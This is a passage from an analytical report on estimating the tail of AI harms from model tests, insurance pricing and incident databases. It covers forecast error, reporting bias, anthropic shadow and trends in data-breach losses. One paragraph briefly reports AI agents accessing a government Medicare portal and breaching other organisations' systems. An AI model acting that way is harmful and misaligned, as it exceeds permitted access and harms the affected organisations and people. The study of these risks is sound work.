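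Their solution is to change the model. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large deployment set, measure the forecast error, and train the model to reduce it. In the password game, this training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. A variant designed to change the model as little as possible cut the error by a factor of 4.4 in a harder version of the game and 3.2 on the toxic prompts.

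The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In one run without the safeguard, the forecast error fell by almost 90%, but the highest chance of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%.

The idea is interesting but so far limited. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, most of the tasks were artificial, and the training covered only kinds of prompt the researchers already knew about. An attack nobody has thought of would be missing from both the training and the test.

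### How often is not how much

An elicitation probability measures how often a behaviour occurs, not how much harm follows. In most of the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the behaviour was a single sentence about a dangerous substance. How many people would die depends on things the model's output doesn't show, such as who reads the sentence, what else they know, whether they act on it and whether anyone stops them.

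Suppose tests correctly show that an AI agent makes an error costing over $1 million once in a million tasks, and firms give it 50 million tasks a year, so about 50 such losses occur each year. With the tails from the earlier worked example, the same test result is consistent with a $100 million loss about every nine years (ξ = 0.7) or with no loss ever exceeding $6 million (ξ = −0.2). Halving the error rate would double the wait for a $100 million loss to about 18 years in the first case, but it would not lower the $6 million maximum in the second.

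Elicitation probabilities have a known endpoint of 1, but that endpoint doesn't limit how much harm a behaviour can cause. A behaviour that a model produces every time could be harmless, while one that it produces once in a billion queries could cause a catastrophe.

Testers could instead score the damage. Schwarzer and Niekum do a simple version of this with an agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps. They score how far the agent's expected result falls short of the best possible one. In principle, a bank could let an agent handle simulated money and apply the same forecasting method to the simulated losses. But a simulation's designers decide what the agent can reach. If the simulated account holds $20,000, no number of tests will produce a loss of $2 million. Such tests could show how often the agent loses everything within its reach, but testers would still need knowledge of the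 mechanism behind the losses to estimate the size of the worst one.

The methods also mostly evaluate one query and one answer at a time. An agent that works for hours can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable alone. The importance-sampling formula extends to multi-turn conversations, but the researchers haven't tested it on them.

### Whether results carry over to the next model

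A test result describes one model. For the five open models in the table above, a record of one model's failures would have been a poor guide to another's. All five had safety training, but the share of requests that eventually got a harmful answer ranged from 18% to nearly 100%.

Small updates can also change the tail. In the gentler version of Schwarzer and Niekum's training, the model still answered ordinary prompts normally, but its highest chance of leaking a password fell by 2.6 orders of magnitude, or about 400-fold. That was an improvement, but it means that a developer who compares two versions on everyday questions could miss a large change in the tail.

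The obvious response is to retest every version. This is much more practical for AI than waiting for a new incident record each time the technology changes, since a developer can rerun 1,000 queries in an afternoon. It is probably the strongest argument for relying on tests. But the developer can't make up for a small test by averaging results over many versions, unless there is some reason to think that their harm distributions have similar tails.

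### Test scores in place of loss data

Insurers have a commercial reason to want tests to work. Trout and colleagues propose using test scores as a substitute for the tables of past losses that insurers normally rely on. The core of their pricing formula is:

expected loss = severity × probability × exposure

Exposure is how much the customer uses AI, ideally measured from usage data instead of revenue or number of staff. The insurer estimates probability from performance evaluations, which simulate normal use and count failures. It then adjusts for the type of system, the business sector and the risk that many customers suffer losses at once, and adds a profit margin.

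Suppose an evaluation finds one costly error per 10,000 tasks, each error costs $500 on average, and the customer runs two million tasks a year. The expected annual loss is $100,000. If a new version makes one error per 50,000 tasks, the expected loss drops to $20,000, and the insurer can cut the price before it has a year of claims data. Two customers whose systems use the same model can also pay different prices if one has better safeguards, whereas an insurer using an industry-wide table would charge both the average.

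Insurers have priced risks by inspection before. According to Trout and colleagues, nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports, and cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for good security. Trout and colleagues want insurers to repeat tests of AI models regularly, and some standards for AI agents already require tests every quarter.

The method is weakest at estimating severity. Trout and colleagues would estimate it partly from incident data, including the costs of similar mistakes by humans, so the method reduces the need for a loss record but doesn't remove it. If the tail is heavy, the $500 average in the example could be far too low, and a more precise error rate wouldn't correct it.

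Supporters of this view argue that red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, can bound how severe the largest losses could be. They think a system that refuses to make unauthorised payments under sustained attack has a shorter tail than one that makes them.

Tests can plausibly compare two systems, but they don't establish a limit on how large a loss could be. Like an incident record, red teaming can prove that a loss of a given size is possible but can't rule out a larger one. Its advantage is that it can sometimes show a loss is possible before anyone has suffered it.

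Not knowing the largest possible loss is a smaller problem for an insurer than for a government, because a policy can limit what the insurer pays. If the limit is $10 million, the insurer mainly needs to know how often claims will occur and how their sizes are distributed below that amount. Tests can estimate the frequency of claims fairly well for a single customer, but the errors don't average out across a portfolio. If 1,000 customers use the same model and the test missed a rare type of failure, the insurer has underpriced all 1,000 policies.

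## What AI incident records contain and what they miss

Insurers who price policies from test results still need data on real losses to estimate severity. The best-known public sources are the AI Incident Database, the MIT AI Incident Tracker and the OECD's AI incident monitor. Whether these sources can support a tail estimate depends on what they record about each incident and which incidents they miss.

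### Three public records

Volunteers submit reports, mainly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors sort them into incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,460 incidents and 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors seem to submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's contents depend heavily on what a small group of people reads.

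The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is an automated database. A news service groups articles about the same event, and language models classify each group as an incident, a hazard that could lead to one, or neither. AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards when Mengesha and colleagues counted them. Some of the incidents are duplicates, because articles about one event can become separate entries if they appear more than four days apart. Others are general articles about a trend.

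*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged both databases with a third, the AIAAIC Repository, and removed duplicates and AIM reports that described no actual harm, leaving 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Companies contribute little to the public record. Among 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator, the companies themselves reported fewer than 2%.

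The MIT tracker takes its incident reports from the AI Incident Database and uses a language model to classify them. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, it now covers 1,600 incidents. It is the most relevant of the three for a tail estimate because it also rates the severity of each incident.

### Severity ratings from a language model

The first version of the rating tool in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) made two requests to the model. The first request produced a summary of the reports and a list of harms. The second rated the severity of the listed harms without showing the model the original reports, because commentary in them had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that the tool's rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents.

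That version used a scale from 0 to 10. According to *June 2025 Update of AI Incident Tracker* (2025), the tracker then switched to five levels and its developers re-rated every incident. MIT now rates 13 types of harm, each from "negligible" to "catastrophic".

Human experts also disagree about severity. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) describes a pilot study in which two reviewers each rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement scored 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models matched the joint ratings at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The models may therefore be no worse than people at this task, but the reviewers' own agreement was low and ten incidents is a very small sample.

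Rating errors matter most at the top of the scale, where there are few incidents. Of the 1,498 incidents that Giudici and colleagues analysed, 10 have the top rating for direct financial harm. If the model wrongly gave that rating to one in 150 of the others, it would produce about ten false top ratings, as many as the record contains in total. The same error rate would hardly change the number of minor incidents.

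The bottom of the scale is unclear too, because "negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of the type in question. Many of the 1,166 incidents rated 1 for direct financial harm probably cost nobody any money.

People have rated fewer incidents. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, developed a classification of AI harms, which had been applied to 214 incidents by the time of *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* edition, human coders rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and couldn't judge another 16.

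### Why ratings don't determine the shape of a tail

Ratings put incidents in order of severity, but the order contains no information about the tail's shape parameter ξ. If severities are exponentially distributed with mean 1, then ξ = 0. Replacing each severity x with e^x keeps the incidents in the same order but gives a power-law tail with ξ = 1. Replacing x with 1 − e^(−x) also preserves the order, but no severity can exceed 1 and ξ = −1. An analyst who knows only the order can't distinguish these three cases, however many incidents there are.

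Numerical limits for each level would help. MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave a panel of experts a scale with the same labels as the tracker's and with limits for some types of harm:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1, negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 |
| 2, minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3, substantial | 1 to 99 deaths | $1 million to $100 million |
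| 4, severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion to over $10 trillion |

The tracker may use different limits. If it uses these, each of the ten incidents rated 5 for direct financial harm cost at least $100 billion, which is hard to believe. The scale also has no level for a loss of $50 billion.

With numerical limits, an analyst who assumes a power law can estimate the tail index α from two counts. If 50 incidents passed $1 million and 10 of those passed $100 million:

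α = ln(50/10) / ln(100/1) ≈ 0.35

The data provide almost no test of the assumption. A generalized Pareto distribution has two parameters, ξ and σ, and the counts in the three levels above $1 million give only two independent proportions, so the analyst can usually match those proportions exactly, whether or not the model is right.

Wide levels also hide any endpoint that lies inside them. For example, a pathway that could never kill more than 200 people and one that could kill 900,000 would both produce incidents rated 4. The problem is worse at the top level, which has no upper limit.

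### What researchers have measured so far

In a study published in September 2026, Giudici and colleagues treat the ratings as ranks and measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Economists use Lorenz curves to show how unequally income is distributed, and summarise them with the Gini index. The study uses a Lorenz zonoid, which extends the curve to several quantities at once. Here the quantities are the numbers of incidents at each level, counted separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm.

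Environmental harm gets the highest score on one of the study's two main indices, 0.461, and malicious content the lowest, 0.359. A high score doesn't show that a kind of harm is severe, because the score would be 0.462 if every incident had the same rating, whether "negligible" or "catastrophic". Environmental harm scores so high because almost every incident is rated negligible for it. An earlier version of MIT's tracker showed only one incident with a higher rating for direct environmental damage.

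Giudici and colleagues warn that a high score doesn't mean greater severity. Another measure in their study, which does use the order of the ratings, almost reverses the ranking for direct harm, putting malicious content first and environmental harm last. Both measures describe the distribution of the existing ratings without fitting a tail.

No published study appears to fit a tail to AI incidents with severity measured in deaths or dollars. Trout and colleagues warn that losses from AI agents "could become heavy-tailed" if people make little effort to control the largest risks, but this is a judgment about the future rather than an estimate.

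The closest work is on cyber insurance. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (2026) reports that the literature contains too few large cyber catastrophes to test whether their costs follow a power law. It therefore examines smaller events from insurance claims, which it calls "cyber kittens", and finds that a power law is plausible for them. It then draws conclusions about losses of $100 billion or more by assuming that catastrophes come from the same distribution. Someone with good data on small AI losses could use the same method, but would have to defend the same assumption.

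### The reporting funnel

Even perfect severity data would cover only the incidents that reach a database. Mengesha and colleagues describe a funnel of six filters that an incident must pass:

1. **Detection.** The harm happens and somebody could notice it.
2. **Attribution.** Somebody recognises it as a failure of AI. A person refused a loan may never learn that a model made the decision.
3. **Recording.** Somebody creates a record, and the record survives.
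4. **Disclosure.** The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. **Capture.** The database picks up the report.
6. **Scope.** The report fits the database's definition of an incident.

If an incident has a 70% chance of passing each filter, it has only a 12% chance of passing all six. The chances vary widely between incidents. A chatbot that shocks an American user and goes viral is likely to get through, as is a fatal crash of a driverless car that a regulator investigates. In another of Mengesha and colleagues' examples, a credit-scoring model in a country where few people speak English penalises residents of certain postcodes. The harm is spread thinly, no individual can afford to pursue it, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having named the problem.

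One study of chatbots and self-harm gives an idea of how much incident records miss. It estimates that in 2025, American users had about 4 million conversations about suicide or self-harm in which a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The AI Incident Database had 12 matching entries for that year. The estimate is rough, partly because it extends figures from OpenAI to other companies' chatbots, but no plausible correction would close the gap.

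The 12 entries also show how a database can make many separate cases look like one huge event. Together they describe between 10,000 and 110,000 cases, nearly all of which come from two entries that summarise many separate conversations. An analyst who measured severity by the number of cases would treat each summary as a single incident and find a very heavy tail.

New laws will close only some of the gaps in incident records. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities, who have no duty to publish the reports. Laws in California and, from 2027, New York cover only a few developers of the most advanced models, and reports under those laws are also confidential.

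### How size-dependent reporting changes the tail

Under-reporting distorts a tail estimate only if the chance of being recorded depends on size. Suppose that the true tail is a power law with index α, so that the probability density of a loss of size x is proportional to x^(−α−1). Let r(x) be the chance that a loss of size x enters the record. The density of recorded losses is then proportional to:

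r(x) × x^(−α−1)

If r(x) is the same for all sizes, it cancels out. A database that records a random 2% of incidents understates how often they happen and makes the estimate of α less precise, but doesn't bias it.

If larger losses are more likely to be recorded, with r(x) growing as x^γ over some range, then the density of recorded losses in that range is proportional to x^(−(α−γ)−1), a power law with index α − γ. With γ = 0.3, a loss ten times as large is twice as likely to be recorded, and a true index of 1.2, which implies a finite mean, appears as 0.9, which implies an infinite one.

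A bias of that size could easily arise. An incident's chance of passing all six filters is the product of its chances at each one, so the filters' exponents add up. If a tenfold increase in size makes an incident 12% more likely to pass each filter, it roughly doubles the incident's chance of passing all six.

The usual remedy for missing small events is to raise the threshold, since r(x) must stop growing once it reaches 100%. But there may be too few recorded losses above that point. If a database records 5% of $10,000 losses and γ is 0.3, it records every loss only above about $220 million. With a true index of 1.2, only about one recorded loss in 10,000 is that large. AIM may also split a major incident into several entries because newspapers keep covering it, so the number of entries per incident can keep rising with size even above the point where AIM records every incident.

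Suppressing large events has the opposite effect. If r(x) falls as x^(−0.3), a true index of 0.9 appears as 1.2 in the record, so an infinite mean looks finite. This could happen if companies settle their most expensive failures in private, or if governments keep serious incidents secret for national security reasons.

Missing a small number of the largest events can make the tail look much thinner than it is. In *Estimation and Inference about Tail Features with Tail Censored Data*, Wang and Xiao (2020) simulated samples from four distributions with ξ = 0.5, hid the largest 1% of values and applied the Hill estimator to the top 5%. The average estimate was between 0.32 and 0.38. In samples of 5,000, almost none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value. A larger sample makes this worse, because the interval narrows around the wrong number. When Wang and Xiao hid only the largest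 0.1% of values, the average error was 0.04 or less.

One way to correct the bias is to include in the model a certain number of events that exceeded the largest observed one by an unknown amount. For AI incidents, nobody knows what that number should be.

The direction of the bias probably differs between pathways. Mengesha and colleagues say that databases favour acute and dramatic harm, which suggests a positive γ for accidents. γ may be negative for diffuse harms, because a small harm to each of a million people can be harder to notice than a large harm to one person. Records of fatal driverless-car crashes may be the least biased, because regulators investigate these crashes and few are likely to be missing, whatever their size.

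An analyst could try to measure γ by comparing two databases. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents with losses of about $1 million, another lists 300, and 100 appear in both. The second database contains half of the first one's incidents, so if the two record incidents independently, it contains about half of all such incidents, and the true total is about 600. Repeating this for larger losses would show how an incident's chance of being recorded changes with its size. But the AI Incident Database and AIM draw on many of the same news stories, so their overlap is larger than chance would produce, which makes the records look more complete than they are.

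Even biased incident records could still show that a tail is getting heavier, though not how heavy it is. If the bias stays constant, it cancels out of comparisons over time, so a fall in the recorded index from 1.2 to 0.9 would mean that the true index had also fallen by 0.3, whatever γ is. This works as long as journalists' interest in AI and the databases' own methods don't change in ways that affect γ. Mengesha and colleagues make a similar argument for trends in the amount of harm.

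### Incidents that surface months later

Some incidents are missing from a record only because nobody has disclosed them yet. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, and the government received a report of it in September. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached other organisations' systems in incidents going back to April. A May incident during a test of Google's Gemini was confirmed in September. A database that stopped adding incidents at the end of June would probably have contained none of these.

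A delay that is the same for all incidents only makes the record a few months out of date. Delays affect the tail if serious incidents take longer to become public, for example because lawyers and investigators get involved. The most recent part of the record would then look too mild, and an analyst might mistake this for an improvement in safety. Three cases are too few to show whether delays grow with severity.

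To study reporting delays, researchers would need to know when each incident began as well as when it became public. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to company filings but could determine when the harm began for only 1,036. For the other 865, they used the date in the database.

### Events that end the record

In more extreme cases, data are missing because an event destroyed the means of recording it. Wang and Xiao give an example from economics, a dataset of national economic collapses that covers 36 countries from 1870 to 2005 and has about 5,000 observations. Figures for four countries are missing during the Second World War because their governments had collapsed or were fighting. Those gaps are only about 0.1% of the data, but they probably include some of the worst collapses. When Wang and Xiao allowed for them, the estimated tail was significantly heavier.

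Economists could make that correction because other countries' records survived and showed where the gaps were. An AI incident that disabled news organisations or communications in one region might leave a similar gap, which people elsewhere could notice. But if an event killed everyone or ended record-keeping, nobody would be left to notice the gap, so every record anyone can consult comes from a history in which no such event has happened.

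In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue that this makes people underestimate the risk of human extinction. Imagine 100 planets with life, each with a 50% chance of a catastrophe during some past period. Life survives the catastrophe 10% of the time. About 50 planets escape it, 5 are hit but survive, and 45 lose all their inhabitants. Observers remain on 55 planets, and on only 5 of those, or 9%, do they find a catastrophe in their past. If they took that as the risk, they would underestimate it by a factor of more than five. In general, if the catastrophe has probability P and life survives it with probability Q, the share of surviving planets with a catastrophe in their past is:

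PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

This share falls towards zero as Q does, even when the catastrophe is very likely. The deadliest events are therefore the most underrepresented in the histories observers can study. Ćirković and colleagues call the missing histories an anthropic shadow, and suggest that estimates of risks such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions may need correcting for it.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that we could never find an extinction event in our own past, but denies that this biases estimates the way survivorship bias does. The main issue is whether our survival counts as evidence.

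Suppose observers on a planet that has never had a catastrophe want to compare a risk of 50% with a risk of 1%. If their survival counts as evidence, they should compare the planet's chance of escaping catastrophe under each hypothesis. That chance is 50% under the first and 99% under the second, so their clean history favours the lower risk by about two to one. Someone watching safely from another planet would reach the same conclusion, and no correction is needed.

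The shadow argument instead uses the probability of a clean history among planets that still have observers. With Q at 10%, the two probabilities are 91% and 99.9%, so a clean history is almost no evidence of safety.

Thomas's argument seems stronger. A person who survives a round of Russian roulette could not have observed the other outcome, but still has some reason to think the gun was empty. Someone who surveys only the surviving planets and wants an average for all 100 has to account for the 45 dead ones, but those 45 give the observers on one planet no reason to ignore their own planet's survival.

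The disagreement makes little practical difference for AI because the record is so short. Even if Thomas is right and survival counts fully as evidence, ten years without an extinction event would rule out only annual risks above 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

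## Whether past incidents describe a fast-changing technology

The 26% figure assumes that the annual risk was the same in all ten years. Forecasts from a fitted tail rely on a similar assumption, called stationarity, which is probably the least realistic assumption in the analysis of AI harms. Trout and colleagues expect actuarial models of AI agents to lag permanently behind the technology. Statisticians can build change into a model, but only if the record is long enough to measure that change.

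### Letting the tail change over time

The usual repair keeps the generalized Pareto distribution but lets its scale depend on time t, for example:

σ(t) = exp(c₀ + c₁t)

With t in years, c₁ = 0 means the scale is constant and c₁ = 0.69 means it doubles every year. Analysts estimate c₀, c₁ and the shape parameter ξ together by maximum likelihood. If ξ is negative, the endpoint u − σ(t)/ξ moves with the scale, so a harm can be bounded at every moment without having a fixed limit. Analysts can also let ξ change over time, but they often hold it constant because even a constant ξ is hard to estimate.

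A model can use a covariate, or another measured quantity, in place of time. If the covariate is the number of tasks AI agents perform, for example, the model can estimate what would happen if usage doubled, instead of just continuing a trend. But usage, capability and the number of agents have all risen together, so a short record can't show which of them makes losses larger.

Each extra parameter makes the estimates less precise. Take 100 exceedances spread evenly over four years, with an exponential tail:

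| What the analyst estimates | Typical error in the scale |
|---|---|
| One constant scale | 10% |
| Today's scale, allowing for a trend | 20% |
| The scale two years from now | 36% |
| The scale four years from now | 53% |

Allowing for a trend doubles the error in the estimate of today's scale, so the analyst needs four times as many events to restore the original precision. The last two rows also assume that the trend continues unchanged.

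*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* uses a likelihood-ratio test to check whether the tail index of breach sizes changed over time. Its data are 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records each, from 2007 to April 2015. A power law with an upper limit and a constant tail index has a log-likelihood of −1,020.7. Letting the index fall steadily over time adds one parameter and raises the log-likelihood to −1,017.0. The test statistic is twice the improvement, or 7.4. If there were no trend, chance alone would produce a value at least that large only about 0.6% of the time.

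The forecasts depended heavily on the choice of model. For 2019, the stationary model gave an expected total of 237 million lost records. The model with a falling index gave 581 million, and one that also let the maximum breach size grow gave 1.02 billion. The growth of the maximum was estimated from only 50 very large breaches. The fitted maximum was about 200 million records in 2015 and would rise by half in five years, but Wheatley and colleagues' later data include a hack of 3 billion records. The earlier paper had warned that its limit might not hold, partly because Facebook alone had data on 1.4 billion users.

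### How far back to look

A simpler approach is to discard old incidents and fit a stationary model to the rest. Keeping incidents from a long period includes out-of-date ones, while a short period contains too few to fit the model well.

Suppose there are n exceedances a year with an exponential tail, and the logarithm of the scale grows by g a year. A window of T years has a sampling error of about 1/√(nT). The average event in it is T/2 years old, so the estimate also lags behind the current scale by about gT/2. The combined squared error is smallest when:

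T = (2 / (n g²))^(1/3)

With 50 exceedances a year, this gives:

| Growth in the scale | Best window | Exceedances in the window | Typical error in the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 2.6 years | 128 | 11% |
| Doubling every year | 5 months | 22 | 26% |
| Doubling every four months | 2.5 months | 10 | 38% |

More frequent events reduce the error only slowly, because the best window also gets shorter. Halving the error takes eight times as many events per year. Ten exceedances may be enough for a rough estimate of the scale, but they provide almost no information about the shape parameter ξ. If the estimate of ξ were zero, the 95% interval would run from about −0.6, which implies a nearby upper limit on harm, to about 0.6, which implies infinite variance.

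Reporting delays also affect a short window more than a long one. Wheatley and colleagues found that half of the US business breaches in one database appeared there within 49 days, but a tenth took more than 570. Trout and colleagues estimate that AI agents go through a full cycle of development, deployment and learning in about eight months, compared with ten years for cars. If incidents involving agents were reported with the same delays as breaches, a tenth of those from one generation would enter the record only after two more generations had completed the cycle.

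For breaches, at least, Wheatley and colleagues found no sign that delays grow with severity.

### How pooling can create a power law

Combining periods with different scales can produce a heavy tail that none of them has. Suppose that losses within each month are exponential with rate λ. The rate is 1 divided by the average loss, so it describes the size of losses and not how often they occur:

P(X > x | λ) = e^(−λx)

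Now let λ vary from month to month according to a gamma distribution, a flexible distribution for positive quantities, with shape a and rate b. Its density is b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a), where Γ is the gamma function. If each month has the same number of losses, the pooled tail is the average of e^(−λx) over all values of λ:

P(X > x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λx) × b^a λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ) / Γ(a) dλ

The two exponentials combine into e^(−(b+x)λ). The integral of λ^(a−1) e^(−(b+x)λ) is Γ(a)/(b + x)^a, so the gamma functions cancel and leave:

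P(X > x) = (b / (b + x))^a

This is exactly a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ = 1/a and σ = b/a, so no goodness-of-fit test on the pooled losses could reject it, however many losses there were.

With a = 1 and b = $1 million, the pooled distribution has an infinite mean, and about 1% of losses exceed $100 million. Yet the mean loss is finite in every month. In a typical month the mean is about $1.4 million, and a loss of $100 million is practically impossible. The pooled distribution has a heavy tail because a few months have very large means.

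The power law gives the right forecast for a randomly chosen future month if future months' scales come from the same gamma distribution, but it gives the wrong forecast for next month if the analyst could have known that month's scale, for example from a trend.

Analysts can check whether a tail is just a result of pooling different years by removing the estimated change over time from the data before testing the tail's shape. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* converts every breach to its 2007 equivalent, and a power law with an upper limit still fits well, so pooling alone does not explain the breach tail.

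The same mathematics applies to the number of incidents. In *Hype and heavy tails*, Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016) found that daily counts of US data breaches vary more than a Poisson distribution with a constant average rate would allow. The counts fit a negative binomial distribution, which results from mixing Poisson distributions whose rates follow a gamma distribution. Edwards and colleagues think the most likely reason is that rates differ across organisations and attackers.

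### How pooling can hide a rising tail

Pooling older and recent incidents can also make the present look safer than it is. The length of tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four months. Nobody has shown that possible losses grow at the same rate, but if they did, they would double six times in two years, a 64-fold increase.

If the current scale is $1 million and incidents are spread evenly over those two years, the average pooled loss is only about $240,000. An analyst who fitted one exponential distribution to the whole record would estimate that a loss has less than a 1 in a billion chance of exceeding $5 million. The true chance is about 1 in 150 now and would be more than 1 in 2 a year later.

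A generalized Pareto fit would do better, because the mixture of scales makes the tail look heavier, which partly offsets the outdated average. But an analyst shouldn't rely on these two errors cancelling out.

If losses follow a pure power law, growth in their scale changes how often they pass a fixed threshold, but not the size distribution or tail index of the losses above it. For example, if every loss becomes 64 times as large and the index is 0.7, losses above any given high level become about 18 times as common. An analyst who sees a stable index therefore also has to check how often losses pass the threshold.

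### The dispute over data breaches

Data breaches are a useful test because several groups have looked for drift in similar records, with different results.

| Study | Breaches | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | All types, mostly US | 2000–2008 | Tail index stable at about 0.7 |
| *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* | All types, worldwide, above 50,000 records | 2007–2015 | Index fell from 0.57 to 0.37 |
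| Edwards and colleagues | All types and sizes, US | 2005–2015 | No trend in size or frequency |
| Wheatley and colleagues | Hacks, US, above 25,000 records | 2005–2017 | Index fell from 0.6–0.7 to 0.3–0.4 |

Wheatley and colleagues estimated the index over a moving window of 50 hacks. It was between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 and between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. They also found that hacks of more than a million records became 19% more frequent each year, compared with 8% for hacks of more than 10,000. These results agree closely. Among hacks of more than 10,000 records, the share above a million would quadruple if the index fell from 0.65 to 0.35, and it would also quadruple if the two growth rates held over the period.

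Maillart and Sornette's result doesn't contradict this, because it covers only the early years, when the index for hacks was similar. Their comparison of different periods was also too imprecise to rule out a modest drift.

The conflict with Edwards and colleagues is harder to resolve. Wheatley and colleagues found a clear trend only for hacks, while accidental disclosures, insider thefts and lost devices were roughly stationary. One difference is that Edwards and colleagues grouped hacks with other malicious breaches. Only 469 of their 781 malicious breaches were hacks, and most of the rest were insider thefts, which would have diluted a trend in hacking.

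The models also differed in the kinds of change they allowed. Edwards and colleagues fitted a lognormal distribution to malicious breaches of every size, with a median of about 3,100 records. They let the distribution's location change over time but held its spread constant. Their model therefore could not represent the largest hacks growing while ordinary breaches stayed the same size, because that would require the spread to increase.

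Repeating the analysis for breaches of at least 500,000 records also showed no trend, but only 93 of those breaches were malicious. With a sample that small, an analyst would have roughly an even chance of detecting a drift as large as the one in hacks, and a smaller chance if other types of breach were mixed in.

Edwards and colleagues chose between models with the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each extra parameter. A strict penalty can hide a real trend, but that doesn't seem to have happened here, because a more lenient criterion gave the same answer.

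Their work is a good reason to be cautious about inferring trends from heavy-tailed data. One industry report implied that the total number of exposed records had risen by 282% in a year, even after a correction for one overstated breach. In simulations with no trend, a rise at least that large occurred in 17.6% of year-to-year comparisons. The number of exposed records can therefore nearly quadruple from one year to the next without any change in the underlying risk.

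Later breaches provide some evidence against their model. The largest breach in their data, which end in September 2015, exposed 130 million records. Their fitted distributions imply about a 1.4% chance of a breach of a billion or more records in the following three years, yet the hack of 3 billion records in Wheatley and colleagues' data became public in that time. This doesn't prove that the tail had changed. The lognormal's tail may have been too thin from the start, since a power law with a constant index of 0.7 would have given about a 13% chance.

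The tail for hacks probably did get heavier. The drop in the index from about 0.65 to 0.35 is around three times its standard error, and better reporting of smaller breaches would have raised the recorded index, so it doesn't explain the drop. But the evidence took more than a decade to accumulate, and an analyst in 2008 or even 2015 could reasonably have concluded that nothing was changing.

Even if the largest breaches are exposing more records over time, they aren't necessarily causing larger financial losses. Wheatley and colleagues cite research suggesting that cyber events have not become more costly, presumably because companies have become better at limiting the damage. Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events*, found no distinct relationship between the number of records affected and the size of the financial loss. They describe the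 frequency and severity of cyber losses as highly variable over time, which suggests that a stationary model of financial losses would be unreliable too.

### Incidents per unit of AI use

The AI record is much too short for this kind of analysis, but Trout and colleagues have tried to measure one part of the change. Their July 2026 report compares the growth of AI incidents with the growth of AI use, the way road safety researchers count deaths per mile driven.

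The incident index averages four series: generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's disclosures, and Anthropic's disclosures. The companies' disclosures include banned accounts and reports of illegal content. The usage index combines Gemini and ChatGPT users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text models process, and business spending on model access. Business spending counts twice. Each series is measured relative to its own 2023 level where data for that year exist.

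By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index 19 times. Incidents grew by about 100% a year and usage by about 350%, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%.

The direction of this result doesn't depend much on which series are included. Leaving out any one series gives a fall of 69% to 89%. Leaving out two gives a clear fall in 35 of 36 cases, and the exception relies on company disclosures with little data for 2023. But these checks can't detect a bias that affects most of the series.

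The size of the fall is less certain. The only comparison within a single company divides OpenAI's moderation actions and reports by ChatGPT messages. From 2024 to 2025, actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%. Comparing the AI Incident Database with business spending gives a fall of 91% over two years. The two ratios cannot both be good measures of the same improvement in safety.

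Trout and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. The index has only three annual data points, depends mostly on consumer use, and combines very different events. They suspect that the press increasingly ignores routine AI failures, which would exaggerate the fall. But company disclosures include harms the companies prevented, and counting these probably makes the fall look smaller.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where the lead author works, did the analysis. Its business is AI insurance, so it benefits if customers believe that AI is dangerous enough to need insurance but safe enough to insure affordably. The report's findings of fewer incidents per use and larger worst cases fit that message well, which is a reason to want an independent replication, though the report explains how to build the index.

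The index also has no data on how severe incidents are. For that, Trout and colleagues rely on examples. In one, a Minnesota solar company sued Google in 2025 over false claims in Google's AI search results, which allegedly cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. They read such cases as signs of a thickening tail.

Larger worst cases are weak evidence that the distribution of losses has changed, because more incidents produce a larger maximum even if the distribution stays the same. If losses follow a power law with an index of 0.7, having 3.8 times as many incidents a year makes the typical largest loss of the year almost seven times as large.

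The tail can also thicken while incident rates fall. With the same index, a tenfold increase in scale would offset an 80% fall in incidents per unit of use, leaving large losses as frequent per unit of use as before. Even with no increase in scale, the total number of large losses would have risen 3.8-fold because usage grew so much. A government that has to respond to disasters needs to plan for that total, whereas an insurer can charge for usage.

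### When change is sudden

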